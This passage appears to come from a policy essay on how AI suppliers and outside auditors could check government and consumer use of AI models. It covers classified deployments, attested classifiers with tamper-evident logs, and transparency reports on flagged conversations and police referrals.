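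In a letter to Amnesty International that May, OpenAI (2026) said AI could help democracies protect people "with appropriate safeguards and meaningful human oversight". Whether that oversight is meaningful depends partly on what the supplier can see.

### What a supplier can see on a classified network

A supplier sees every prompt sent through an ordinary API, but a classified network may have no connection to the supplier. In a declaration to the court, Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said that once Claude runs on such a system, the company cannot see what government users type, change the model or switch it off. He was rebutting the government's fear that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The same lack of access means that Anthropic could not have checked whether those users were keeping to its surveillance limit.

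The supplier's remaining options are mostly available before delivery. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, build in a classifier and test both. It can also keep a hash of the weights it hands over. After delivery, it relies on what the customer chooses to report.

OpenAI's arrangement should do better, because staff with clearances can look at how people use the system and OpenAI can update its classifiers. But secrecy law would stop those staff from telling the public what they saw. If an analyst pastes in 400 messages and asks for a summary of each author's politics, the staff may also be unable to tell from the text whether the authors are American or under what authority the agency collected the messages. And if the agency collected them under Section 702, it could say that it had not "intentionally" monitored any Americans among the authors.

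An enclave could give a supplier some evidence without showing it the data. The supplier could require an attestation that its classifier was running beside the model before releasing the decryption key for the model's weights. Each request could add a committed entry to a tamper-evident log, and the agency could release the log's root hash once a day. The root hash is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about any search, so it should be easier to declassify than almost anything else on the network. An inspector general or cleared staff of a congressional intelligence committee could later open a sample of entries and compare them with the legal authority for each request.

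This approach has serious gaps. The agency owns the machines, and enclaves are weakest against someone with physical access. An agency that disliked a supplier's terms could also run the search on a downloaded open-weight model, with no supplier monitoring its use and no negotiated contract to break. The log would then be accurate but omit the search. A supplier's records can show how an agency used one product, but enforcing limits on surveillance itself requires an auditor who can examine all the agency's tools. The Justice Department lawyers who review the FBI's Section 702 searches come closer to that, but even they missed the filter.

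### Records that would help

Much of what is missing for consumer conversations needs no cryptography. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, already requires a standard report. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* lists its contents, including how many complaints succeeded, how many decisions were automated, indicators of the automated tools' accuracy and the number of human moderators. The common format lets outsiders compare companies, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity*. Anthropic files reports under the Act, but only for the Claude.ai features that the Act covers.

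Companies can also measure accuracy. Microsoft tracks precision and recall for the classifiers that flag searches and prompts on Bing. Precision is the share of a classifier's flags that are right, and recall is the share of real cases it catches. A useful report needs both. The classifier in the million-conversation example has a recall of 99 per cent but a precision of 1 per cent, so publishing only its recall would be very misleading.

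OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and then a new one every six months. It has promised "relevant data", but Rijo notes that it has not committed to any particular figures. The most informative data would be the number of conversations flagged, reviewed, escalated and referred, and what the police found when they followed up.

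Police forces could check part of this, because they receive the referrals. O'Leary promised Canada direct points of contact and more transparency about what OpenAI reports. If the Canadian police published how many referrals they had received, anyone could compare that total with OpenAI's, much as AUDIT's court totals could expose data requests that no judge had logged. Small countries would need to combine the counts from several quarters, since a count of one might identify somebody.

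The companies argue against a fixed public threshold on the grounds that these decisions need judgement. O'Leary calls them "complex, challenging decisions" that have to balance users' privacy against public safety, and Tumbler Ridge is a fair example of a strict rule failing. People could also learn from an exact rule what to leave out of a threat. These are good reasons not to publish the detailed criteria, but they do not apply to counts, error rates or outcomes. An outside reviewer could also still read a random sample of referrals and some of the flags that staff dismissed. The dismissed flags matter because OpenAI did not refer the Tumbler Ridge case, so a review limited to the 200 referrals would have missed it.
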